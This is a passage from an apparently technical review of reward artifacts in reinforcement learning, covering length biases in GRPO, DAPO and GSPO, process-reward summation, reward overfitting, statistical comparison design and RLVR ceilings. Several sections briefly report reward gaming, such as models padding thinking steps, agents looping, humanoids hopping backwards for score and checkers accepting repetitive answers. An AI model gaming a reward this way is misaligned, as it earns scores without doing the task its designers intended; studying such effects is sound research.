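Answers can also grow when the objective doesn't divide by each answer's own length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a small Qwen3 base model with DAPO's objective. When they used each batch of answers for a single update, answers grew throughout training and test scores remained stable. With DAPO's usual batch settings, which allow 16 updates from each batch, answers became shorter and scores fell. Because the objective was the same in both cases, the batch settings caused the difference in length trends.

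Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue instead that answers grow mainly because GRPO gives every token the same advantage, whatever that token contributed, and then scales it by length. The length scaling does systematically favour long answers, at least among wrong ones, but the equal advantage is a doubtful source of bias. When the only reward comes at the end, every token has the same reward still to come, so the standard gradient also gives them all equal credit. This makes the updates noisy, but it does not systematically favour long answers unless they are more often correct.

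The same division can even make answers shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines GSPO, a relative of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio per answer and clips whole answers instead of single tokens. With common settings, this clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones from the updates. Correct answers then dominate the updates, and among correct answers the division favours short ones. When the researchers trained a vision-language model with each method, keeping everything else the same, its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

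Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's part of the GSPO objective by its length, which cancels the division. These are the results for two text models:

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | Average score, GSPO | Average score, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

LUSPO keeps GSPO's whole-answer ratio, which someone could have blamed for GSPO's shrinking answers and lagging scores. Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the bias in GRPO "not very significant", because correct and wrong answers roughly balance in each update. They argue this from the formula, since they corrected GSPO and not GRPO. They also found that adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made the vision-language model's answers grow longer under GSPO as well.

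The length division seems to have little effect on GRPO's accuracy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with a version that changed only the length division, replacing it with DAPO's average over tokens. Over eight mathematics tests, the average scores were:

| Model size | GRPO | GRPO with token average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 35.9% | 36.5% |
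| 3 billion parameters | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | 51.8% | 51.9% |

The experiments limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so a larger difference could still appear with longer answers. The paper's own method, which learns during training how much weight to give long answers, scored 1.0 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO.

The bias could also have distorted other findings about GRPO. Mu and colleagues trained models on only correct answers, only wrong answers, or both. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.8% to 34.0% with correct answers, to 35.0% with wrong answers and to 36.4% with both. When they limited answers to about 8,000 tokens, the model trained on wrong answers lost 5.3 points and the one trained on correct answers lost 3.8. They concluded that correct answers mainly help a model fit its training conditions. The length bias could also explain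 the larger loss, because training on wrong answers alone leaves nothing to offset the preference for long wrong answers. Mu and colleagues checked for this and report that their findings held despite the bias.

Removing the length division could make an update much noisier if a few answers are very long. Without the division, an answer's contribution is a sum over its tokens. If the random errors in the terms are roughly independent, the variance of this sum grows in proportion to the answer's length, while the variance of an average shrinks.

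Keeping the division by answer length can also make training unstable. Nohara and colleagues found that GRPO trained unstably on the small Qwen3 base model, where wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. Early in training, the lengths of this model's answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 110% of their mean, so dividing by length gave the answers very unequal weights. On a model that had already learned to write long reasoning, the figure was 45%, and GRPO was stable. They compared GRPO with DAPO's token average, so their results don't show how noisy Dr. GRPO would be.

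Even if the bias causes part of the growth, the extra length may still be useful. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with various length penalties and compared their average answer length with their accuracy. In many cases, accuracy peaked at a medium length. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of the 2024 AIME problems when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens. When trained without a penalty, it averaged over 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5%. The decline remained when they doubled the length limit in testing, so truncated answers don't explain it.

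However, the model's most common answer was correct more often as length increased. Suppose a model gets one problem right in 90% of attempts and another in 30%, and gives the same wrong answer to the second in 40% of attempts. After training for longer answers, it gets them right in 70% and 45% of attempts, and its wrong attempts are spread over many different answers. Its average accuracy falls from 60% to 57.5%, but its most common answer is now right for both problems. On the harder 2025 AIME, two of the models were still gaining accuracy at the greatest lengths tested.

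These results suggest that the length bias explains only part of the growth in answer length. It best explains the growth that continues after rewards level off and the extra length of wrong answers. It can't explain why answers also grew under Dr. GRPO and DAPO, where longer reasoning may have earned more reward. None of these experiments retrained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a corrected objective, so the share of its growth that came from the bias is unknown. Length alone is weak evidence of better reasoning, since the data, the batch settings and the clipping rule can each affect whether answers get longer or shorter.

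### Adding up scores for individual steps

A related problem arises with process reward models, which are networks that score each step of an answer and so can provide feedback before the final result. They work well for choosing the best of many finished answers, but they have a poor record as a source of reward in training. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's report on R1 lists them among its unsuccessful attempts.

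Cheng and colleagues noticed that researchers combined step scores one way when choosing between finished answers and another way in training. To choose between answers, they usually judged each one by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a solution. In training, they followed the usual definition of return and added the scores up, even though the quality of a solution still depended on its weakest step.

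One of their training examples shows the consequence. The model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and six steps of solution, with the first mistake at step 5. The table gives each step's score and the credit it receives from three ways of combining the scores, before subtracting a baseline:

| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Lowest score | Smoothed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
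| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

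When credit is the sum of step scores, training encourages all three thinking steps and discourages every step of the solution. A model can earn more reward by thinking without solving the problem, as the agents in earlier examples earned more by looping than by reaching the goal. When credit is the lowest step score instead, every step up to and including the worst one gets the same negative credit, and later steps get none.

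Cheng and colleagues call their method PURE. It approximates the lowest score by multiplying each score rᵢ by a weight and then adding up the results as usual:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Low scores get large weights, and as the setting T approaches zero, only the lowest score counts. The last column of the table uses T = 1, which puts the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

They trained three Qwen2.5 models with step scores alone, final-answer checks alone, or both. Summing the step scores made training collapse almost immediately. With the new rule, step scores alone gave results comparable to those from final-answer checks and took about 30% as many training steps. Their best model, which also used final-answer checks on a tenth of the training problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests.

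Changing how the scores were combined was enough to prevent the collapse, so the collapse was a reward artifact. This does not tell us why DeepSeek's attempts failed, because Cheng and colleagues did not repeat them. Under their rule, a model can also protect its reward by writing very few steps, since another step can never raise the lowest score. They saw models cut their answers to a single step or none at all, and they chose a baseline partly to prevent the single-step answers. Some runs also collapsed because the answer checker accepted long, repetitive answers as correct.

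Avoiding a collapse doesn't guarantee that step scores help. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their system, SeekJudge, uses a 9-billion-parameter model to score both the whole attempt and each step. By default, the reward for attempt i is

Rᵢ = Sᵢ + 2 × (average step score)

where Sᵢ is the score for the whole attempt. GRPO then gives every step the same advantage. Because the formula averages the step scores, an attempt doesn't earn more just by having more steps.

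In a test on presentation software, adding the average step score raised the success rate from 33.6% to 38.8%. This 5.2-point gain is encouraging but uncertain, because repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 3. Training with a simpler reward, based only on whether the whole attempt succeeded, had already reached 35.9%.

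Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own advantage by adding twice that step's score to Rᵢ. They trained two models on tasks in a web browser, presentation software and the operating system. Compared with the default reward, success rates changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Browser | Presentations | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
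| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

The average fell by 3.4 points for the first model and barely changed for the second, so there was no consistent gain. Each domain had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and the largest changes were in the same domain but in opposite directions.

The result also depends on how Wan and colleagues assigned credit. Each step received its own score and the shared reward for the attempt, but no separate share of later scores. If an agent opened the wrong file in a way that looked reasonable and then edited it, the edit could get a low score while the step that caused the mistake kept a high one. PURE passes the penalty for a bad step back to the steps before it, but Wan and colleagues did not test that rule on their agents.

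## Running a comparison that can separate method from reward

A change of reward can matter more than a change of method. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The researchers used each one to train a PPO agent for a million steps. The best agent pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did. PPO could therefore have beaten or lost to another method by a wide margin, depending on which of the eight rewards a researcher used. An experiment has to vary both the reward and the method to separate their effects.

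### Crossing methods with rewards

The design is a grid, with a row for each method and a column for each way of handling the reward.

1. Fix the task score before training starts. It should be something like success rate, distance covered or accuracy, and must stay the same in every cell of the grid.
2. Train every method with every reward. The columns should include at least one reward that someone has tuned for each method.
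3. Give every cell the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of settings to try. Retune the learning rate in each cell, since the best rate can depend on the reward scale.
4. Rerun the best settings in each cell with new random seeds. A seed determines the random numbers in a run, such as the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions.
5. Report an interval for each difference between methods, and show the individual runs.

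Even when the score is fixed, the behaviour that earned it should be checked. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also trained simulated humanoids to walk and crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts that scored about as well by making the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place.

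Suppose an experiment with two methods and two rewards gives these success rates:

| Method | Reward tuned for A | Reward tuned for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% |
| B | 50% | 80% |

A researcher who used only the reward tuned for A would report that A is better by 30 points. With the reward tuned for B, B is better by 25. The interaction is the difference between A's leads under the two rewards, 30 − (−25) = 55 points, and it measures how much the comparison depends on the reward. Averaging over the two rewards gives A a lead of 2.5 points, which doesn't match the result under either one. When each method uses the reward tuned for it, they tie at 80%.

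If B had scored 25% with the reward tuned for B, A would lead by 30 points in both columns, and the interaction would be zero. The reward would still affect the scores, but it would not explain the gap.

An interaction is harder to measure than a single lead because it combines the random errors of four averages instead of two. If success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds, ten seeds per cell give a 95% interval of about ±14 points for a single lead and ±19 for the interaction. With three seeds per cell, the interval for a single lead is about ±34 points, so even a 30-point lead could be due to chance.

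Experiments described earlier in this report filled in parts of such a grid. The drone-racing study tested three of the four cells, and *Meta-World+* retrained several methods on two sets of rewards.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) ran all four cells in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They compared PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older method that limits each policy update in a more complicated way. The standard PPO code contained nine additions that had little to do with PPO's central idea, including reward scaling, reward clipping and a falling learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues removed them from PPO and added them to TRPO. These are the average returns on two MuJoCo tasks:

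| Method | Walker2d, without additions | Walker2d, with additions | Humanoid, without additions | Humanoid, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,735 | 3,292 | 674 | 806 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 3,050 | 586 | 1,030 |

The usual comparison was between PPO with the additions and TRPO without them, which gave PPO a 220-point lead on Humanoid. When both methods have the additions, TRPO leads by 224 points, and when neither has them, PPO leads by 88. On Walker2d, PPO leads when both have the additions and TRPO leads when neither does. PPO's apparent advantage on both tasks therefore came largely from the additions.

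Only part of this is a reward artifact, because most of the nine additions did not change the reward. In a separate test, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO with all 16 combinations of four additions and chose the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling made a significant difference, but so did the learning-rate schedule and network initialization.

### Why one shared reward can be unfair

Giving every method the same reward may still favor one of them, because people usually design a reward while watching one particular algorithm learn from it.

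Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, saw the consequences when they trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk. FastTD3 is a version of TD3 that learns from thousands of simulations at once. The existing reward had been developed for PPO, so they made a second one for FastTD3 with stronger penalties, and tried both rewards with both methods:

| Method | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
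|---|---|---|
| PPO | Natural walk | Slow to train, walks too slowly |
| FastTD3 | Abrupt arm movements, unusable on a robot | Smooth, stable walk |

Each method produced a usable walk only with its own reward. Someone who had tested FastTD3 only with PPO's reward could have wrongly concluded that it cannot learn a natural gait, when the reward was the cause. The evidence is a judgement of how the robots moved, without success rates or intervals, so the size of the interaction between method and reward is unknown. Seo and colleagues add that return, the standard measure, may not show whether a policy is useful in practice. They used the PPO-tuned reward in all their other simulated benchmarks on this software, which if anything should have favoured PPO.

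*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem reward overfitting. A reward function is overfit to an algorithm and its settings if it performs better than another reward function there but worse, on average, across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

Booth and colleagues ran their test in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 such functions with Q-learning, using discounts of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and two learning rates, and ranked them by the agent's score. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across setups, and some rewards that worked very well with one discount or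 learning rate did badly with another.

They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could on this task, choosing the algorithm, the settings and the reward. Of these, 68% overfitted their reward to the rest of their setup, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not do what they intended, although the task was only a small grid.

Designing rewards by trial and error is normal practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until their algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, the discount, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step, so readers of the other nine could not have rebuilt the training objective from the paper.

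Overfitting can also distort an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of an algorithm to find out whether it helps. Booth and colleagues point out that if the designers fitted the reward to the complete algorithm, performance may fall after the removal only because the reward no longer fits. Retuning the reward for the reduced algorithm would separate this effect from the component's own contribution.

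### Two opposite rankings from 2026

Two studies from 2026 each used a single reward to compare PPO, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), and they ranked the three kinds of algorithm in opposite orders. Like TD3, SAC learns from stored data, but it also rewards the policy for acting randomly.

In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 13 recorded movements, such as walking, squatting and hopping. They trained each algorithm five times on each movement, for 65 runs per algorithm. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated sprinter with 136 muscles and measured how far it ran in ten seconds.

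| Algorithm | Imitating movements, training return | Sprinting, distance in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | about 1,530 | about 60 m |
| SAC | about 1,260 | about 100 m |
| TD3 | about 1,080 | about 100 m |

The imitation study used one reward and one settings file for all three algorithms. PPO learns from fresh data while the other two reuse old data, so settings that suit one may not suit the others. The reward measures how closely the robot follows the recording at each step, and the library's standard recipe pairs it with PPO. The study compared the algorithms by training return, although the library can calculate how far a movement departs from the recording. Episodes lasted about equally long with all three algorithms, so falls do not explain the gap.

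In the sprinting study, the advantages may have gone the other way. Wang and colleagues built their system around FastTD3 and took the PPO and SAC code from another project. Their reward is

r = speed − w × pain + alive

where "pain" is the force needed to keep the joints within their limits, w is its weight, and "alive" is a fixed survival bonus. They used it for all three algorithms and describe no separate tuning for PPO. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation for PPO's result, since each of its training iterations used 24 times as many steps. Their measure is also better suited to the purpose, because distance does not depend on the pain penalty or the survival bonus.

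The robots, tasks, rewards and code all differ between these studies, so we can't tell from them why the order reversed. PPO may be better at imitation and worse at sprinting. Each study compares methods under one setup, and its ranking holds for that setup. A good next experiment would be to retrain the sprinter with several survival bonuses, since in the walking tasks described earlier the bonus helped some methods and trapped others.

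A simpler reward can reduce the problem because it offers fewer opportunities for overfitting. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the developers of FastTD3, replaced the usual 20 or more reward terms for walking with fewer than ten. It used nearly the same terms for PPO, FastTD3 and FastSAC, a fast version of SAC, and on two robots. FastTD3 and FastSAC learned to walk in 15 minutes, well ahead of PPO. This setup makes it less likely that PPO lost because the reward was tailored to its rivals, but the paper did not repeat the comparison with rewards tuned separately for each method.

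### Giving each cell the same tuning

Unequal tuning can make two identical methods appear to perform differently. Suppose every setting of both methods has a true success rate of 50%, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher tries 20 settings of one method and 5 of the other and reports the best run of each, the expected results are about 69% and 62%. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes this bias.

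*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) explains why running tuned settings on new seeds isn't enough. If researchers tune once and then run the best settings many times, their confidence interval leaves out the luck involved in tuning, since another round might have found better or worse settings. The final score also doesn't show how much work the tuning took. In the paper's extreme example, an algorithm treats every weight of its policy as a setting. All the learning then happens during tuning, and the algorithm looks perfect once the search has found the best policy.

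Their alternative is to define each algorithm so that it needs no hand tuning, for instance by drawing its settings at random from a stated range for every run. The average then reflects how hard the algorithm is to use rather than the best results it can achieve, so a method that works very well only in a narrow range of settings would score badly.

Several well-known results were reversed when researchers tuned a neglected baseline. One was SimPLe's lead over Rainbow, mentioned at the start of this report. In *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) gave Rainbow the same small amount of game data as SimPLe but trained it on that data more often, and Rainbow overtook SimPLe.

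A similar argument arose over language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without the separate reward model that PPO uses. By 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, and some researchers considered PPO outdated. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that to do well, PPO needed normalized advantages, large batches, and slow updates to the reference model that limits how far the policy may drift. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all the paper's tests, from dialogue to competitive programming. Normalizing advantages is a form of reward handling, while the other two changes are ordinary tuning, so PPO probably lost earlier because of both reward artifacts and poor tuning.

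FastSAC had a similar history. It was unstable in the *FastTD3* paper, and the researchers suspected that rewarding randomness becomes difficult when a robot has many joints to control. In the later paper, the same group stabilized it by changing the network normalization, exploration settings and critic training. It then slightly outperformed FastTD3 on several walking tasks, so the instability was not a limit of SAC.

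The two FastTD3 papers also show why tuning one setting at a time can mislead. FastTD3 trains two critics and combines their estimates. In the first paper, which did not use layer normalization, taking the lower estimate generally worked better. In the second, which did, taking the average worked better. Someone who changed only one of these settings could have rejected a good combination.

### Seeds, intervals and failed runs

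In 2018, Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed that a handful of runs can establish little. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, they trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they looked like the results of two different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant.

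"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" found that different research groups' implementations of the same algorithm gave very different scores. Multiplying the rewards by a constant also had large effects on DDPG, but the best constant varied from task to task. A paper that tested one codebase at one reward scale could therefore make the same method look strong or weak, depending on which ones it used.

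Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed better ways to summarize a few runs on many tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all the scores. They calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling each task's runs and recalculating the mean. When they applied such methods to a popular Atari benchmark, several conclusions that researchers had drawn from single averages became doubtful.

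An interval of this kind measures how precisely the researchers know the average. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) stress in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it does not measure how much one run may differ from another. With more runs, the interval's width shrinks towards zero, but the runs vary just as much. The interquartile mean can even leave out failures, because it ignores the worst quarter of the scores.

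Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores were compatible with a normal distribution, and some had two separate peaks. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed, and all of these failures fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the average.

If 30% of runs fail, an experiment with three seeds has a 34% chance of having no failures. With five seeds the chance is 17%, and with ten it is 3%. Two methods with the same failure rate can therefore look very different in small experiments. A reward that fails only sometimes causes the same problem, as in the earlier experiment where one of three runs with the weaker normalization did as well as the original.

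To measure this variation, Tanaka and Mahmood use the range that contains the middle 90% of runs:

range = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

For tasks with no known limits, the highest and lowest observed scores serve as the limits. On 21 tasks that all the methods could learn to some extent, this range averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, a method that plans with a learned model of the environment. The three methods trained for different numbers of steps, so the comparison is not under equal conditions, but it suggests that PPO needs more seeds than TD-MPC for an equally reliable result.

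The range works best with many runs. With only five, it is close to the gap between the best and worst runs, both of which could change a lot if the experiment were repeated, so it is better to plot every run. A comparison needs to show both an interval for the difference between methods and the spread of the runs, because a method with a slightly higher average may also fail more often.

### Gains that the method did not cause

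A reward artifact can also make a method look better than it is. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated a series of promising results of this kind. To make policy updates less noisy, several new methods subtracted a baseline φ that depended on the action as well as the state. This requires a correction term to keep the updates right on average:

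update = (Â − φ) ∇log π + ∇E[φ]

Here Â is the estimated advantage and π is the probability of the action. The papers attributed their better results to less noise. But Tucker and colleagues measured the noise on standard tasks and found that the learned action-dependent baselines reduced it no more than ordinary ones.

The explanation was in the code for one of these methods, Q-Prop, which divided the first part of the update by its standard deviation σ but not the correction term. If σ is 10, the first part shrinks to a tenth of its proper size relative to the correction. The balance also depends on the reward scale, because multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the first part unchanged but makes the correction ten times larger.

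Tucker and colleagues normalized both parts and reran the experiments with ten seeds. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the corrected Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO, while the original version beat both. Q-Prop's improvement was therefore real, but it came from normalizing only one part, not from the new baseline. Another of the papers had reported that its baseline reduced the noise by up to a factor of a million. Tucker and colleagues traced this to a badly trained value function, and an ordinary baseline achieved a similar reduction.

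A simpler check is to train the method again with a reward that contains no useful information about the task, such as zero everywhere or a random number. If the score still rises, something other than the reward's information must have caused at least part of the gain. The imitation experiments described earlier ran this check with untrained discriminators and revealed a hidden survival bonus.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used this check on offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try out new actions. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On many datasets, the methods still learned good policies, sometimes about as good as those learned from the true rewards.

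Their explanation involves both the method and the data. Many offline methods are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions the dataset does not cover, so the agent learns to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible. If the longer episodes in a dataset are also the better ones, as in many walking tasks, this behavior is enough to keep a robot upright and moving. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method makes good use of rewards.

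Something similar happened with language models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on a set of 500 problems called MATH-500. These are the gains in accuracy with three kinds of reward:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| For correct answers | 29.1 |
| For incorrect answers | 24.1 |
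| At random | 21.4 |

Rewarding correct answers produced the 29.1-point gain in the top row, and random rewards produced almost three quarters of that gain. This leaves 7.7 points for the information about correctness, though the subtraction is only a rough guide because the two effects need not add up. Without the random-reward comparison, a reader might credit the whole gain to learning from correct answers. The same random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models, so the result depends on the model as well as the training method.

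Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping strengthens habits that a model already has. Before training, Qwen wrote its reasoning as code in about 65% of its answers, and these answers were correct more often than the others. After training with random rewards, that share rose above 90%. When the researchers removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

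*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had already seen many of the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model and random rewards did not. Under either explanation, a claim that a new reward or training method improves reasoning needs a run with random rewards, a second family of models, and test problems that the model cannot have seen.

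### The cost of the full design and a cheaper version

Suppose researchers try 20 settings in each cell of a two-by-two grid, with one run per setting, and then rerun each cell's best setting with ten new seeds. This takes 4 × (20 + 10) = 120 runs, twice as many as comparing two methods with one reward. To make the interval account for luck in tuning, they could repeat the whole search ten times, which would take 4 × 20 × 10 = 800 runs. Jordan and colleagues consider this kind of repetition too much computation for most researchers.

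Even 120 runs may be too many. PPO took 36 to 48 hours to train the simulated sprinter on one graphics processor. At 36 hours per run, the 30 runs for a single PPO cell would occupy that processor for 45 days.

There can also be too many possible columns to test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, sees how the trained agent behaves and revises the reward. These systems offer more than 300 options, so the researchers picked 30 by hand and tested each within existing systems, with matched training budgets and intervals. Only four clearly helped.

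They then built a better system by screening 24 configurations on four tasks, mostly with reduced training budgets, and rerunning the last configuration with the full budget. They compared it with other systems on 21 tasks. It kept its lead when they excluded every task used during development, a check against overfitting the design to those tasks.

For a reader who doubts a published result, the most useful experiment is usually to run the losing method with a reward tuned for it. Ten runs could go to finding that reward, ideally with as many attempts as the winner's designers made, and five runs with new seeds to testing it. If the losing method catches up, the published gap was a reward artifact. Five runs of the winning method with the new reward are also worth doing, because a better reward may raise both methods' scores equally and leave the gap as it was. Another five runs with an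 uninformative reward show how much of the winner's score came from learning the task. These 25 runs are enough to detect a large reversal but not a difference of a few points.

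## Judging a gap that remains: does RLVR have a ceiling?

A method may still trail after researchers have retuned its reward, corrected its episode endings and rerun it with enough seeds. The remaining gap could be a limit of the method, or perhaps nobody has tried the right reward yet. A proof can settle which, but only where its assumptions hold. Without a proof, the best evidence of a limit is a gap that stays about the same under many ways of handling the reward, or a score that levels off however much computing power the method gets.

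RLVR trains language models on automatically checked answers. Researchers have used all this evidence to argue about whether such training can teach a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### Ceilings fitted to training curves

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with compute. They fitted each training run with the curve

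R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R(C) is the share of correct answers after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two recipes start at 30% and both have B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 4,000. The first leads 46% to 36% after 2,000 GPU-hours but trails 50% to 54% after 8,000, so someone who compared them only at 2,000 would choose the recipe with the lower ceiling.

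Khatri and colleagues started from a recipe close to GRPO and changed one choice at a time, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The clearest effect came from using 32-bit numbers in the last layer, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that writes the answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, and the higher precision reduces this mismatch. Replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO's, or with CISPO, which caps the probability ratios without dropping any tokens, also raised the ceiling substantially. So did larger batches, longer answers and a larger model.

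Other choices mainly affected training speed. A setup that passes each updated model straight to the machines that generate answers reached about the same ceiling much sooner. Results were similar whether advantages were divided by each question's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all.

Someone who had seen only the first recipe might have called 0.52 the ceiling of RLVR, but a change in rounding alone raised it. The effect of each choice also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings of these runs were all within about 0.02 of each other, roughly the difference between identical runs. Going back to DAPO's loss mostly slowed training, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77.

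A fitted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve above predicted a ceiling of 0.645 when fitted to the first half, close to where the run levelled off. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from nearly the same data. Leaving the first 5,000 hours out of the fit lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 but didn't change the other curve's.

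Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the two were often almost indistinguishable. When they trained for another 150 steps, a model trained only on mathematics followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. A claimed ceiling is therefore convincing only if the run is long enough to show the curve bending, and even then it may apply only to that recipe and dataset.

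### More reliable, but on fewer problems

Khatri and colleagues measured the average success rate of single answers, or pass@1. The best-known argument that RLVR has a limit uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance that one answer to a problem is correct, then pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 and pass@256 can rank models differently. Suppose one model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and another solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The second model scores higher at pass@1, 45% to 5%, but the first scores higher at pass@256, nearly 100% to 50%.

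Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many trained models. They compared Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, with k up to 128 or 1,024. They also tested two models on programming and one on problems with images. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. The original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points on the Minerva benchmark at k = 128.

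They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves with GRPO and tested it at several stages, on 821 competition problems kept aside from training and on MATH500, the 500-problem test mentioned earlier:

| Model | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
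| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

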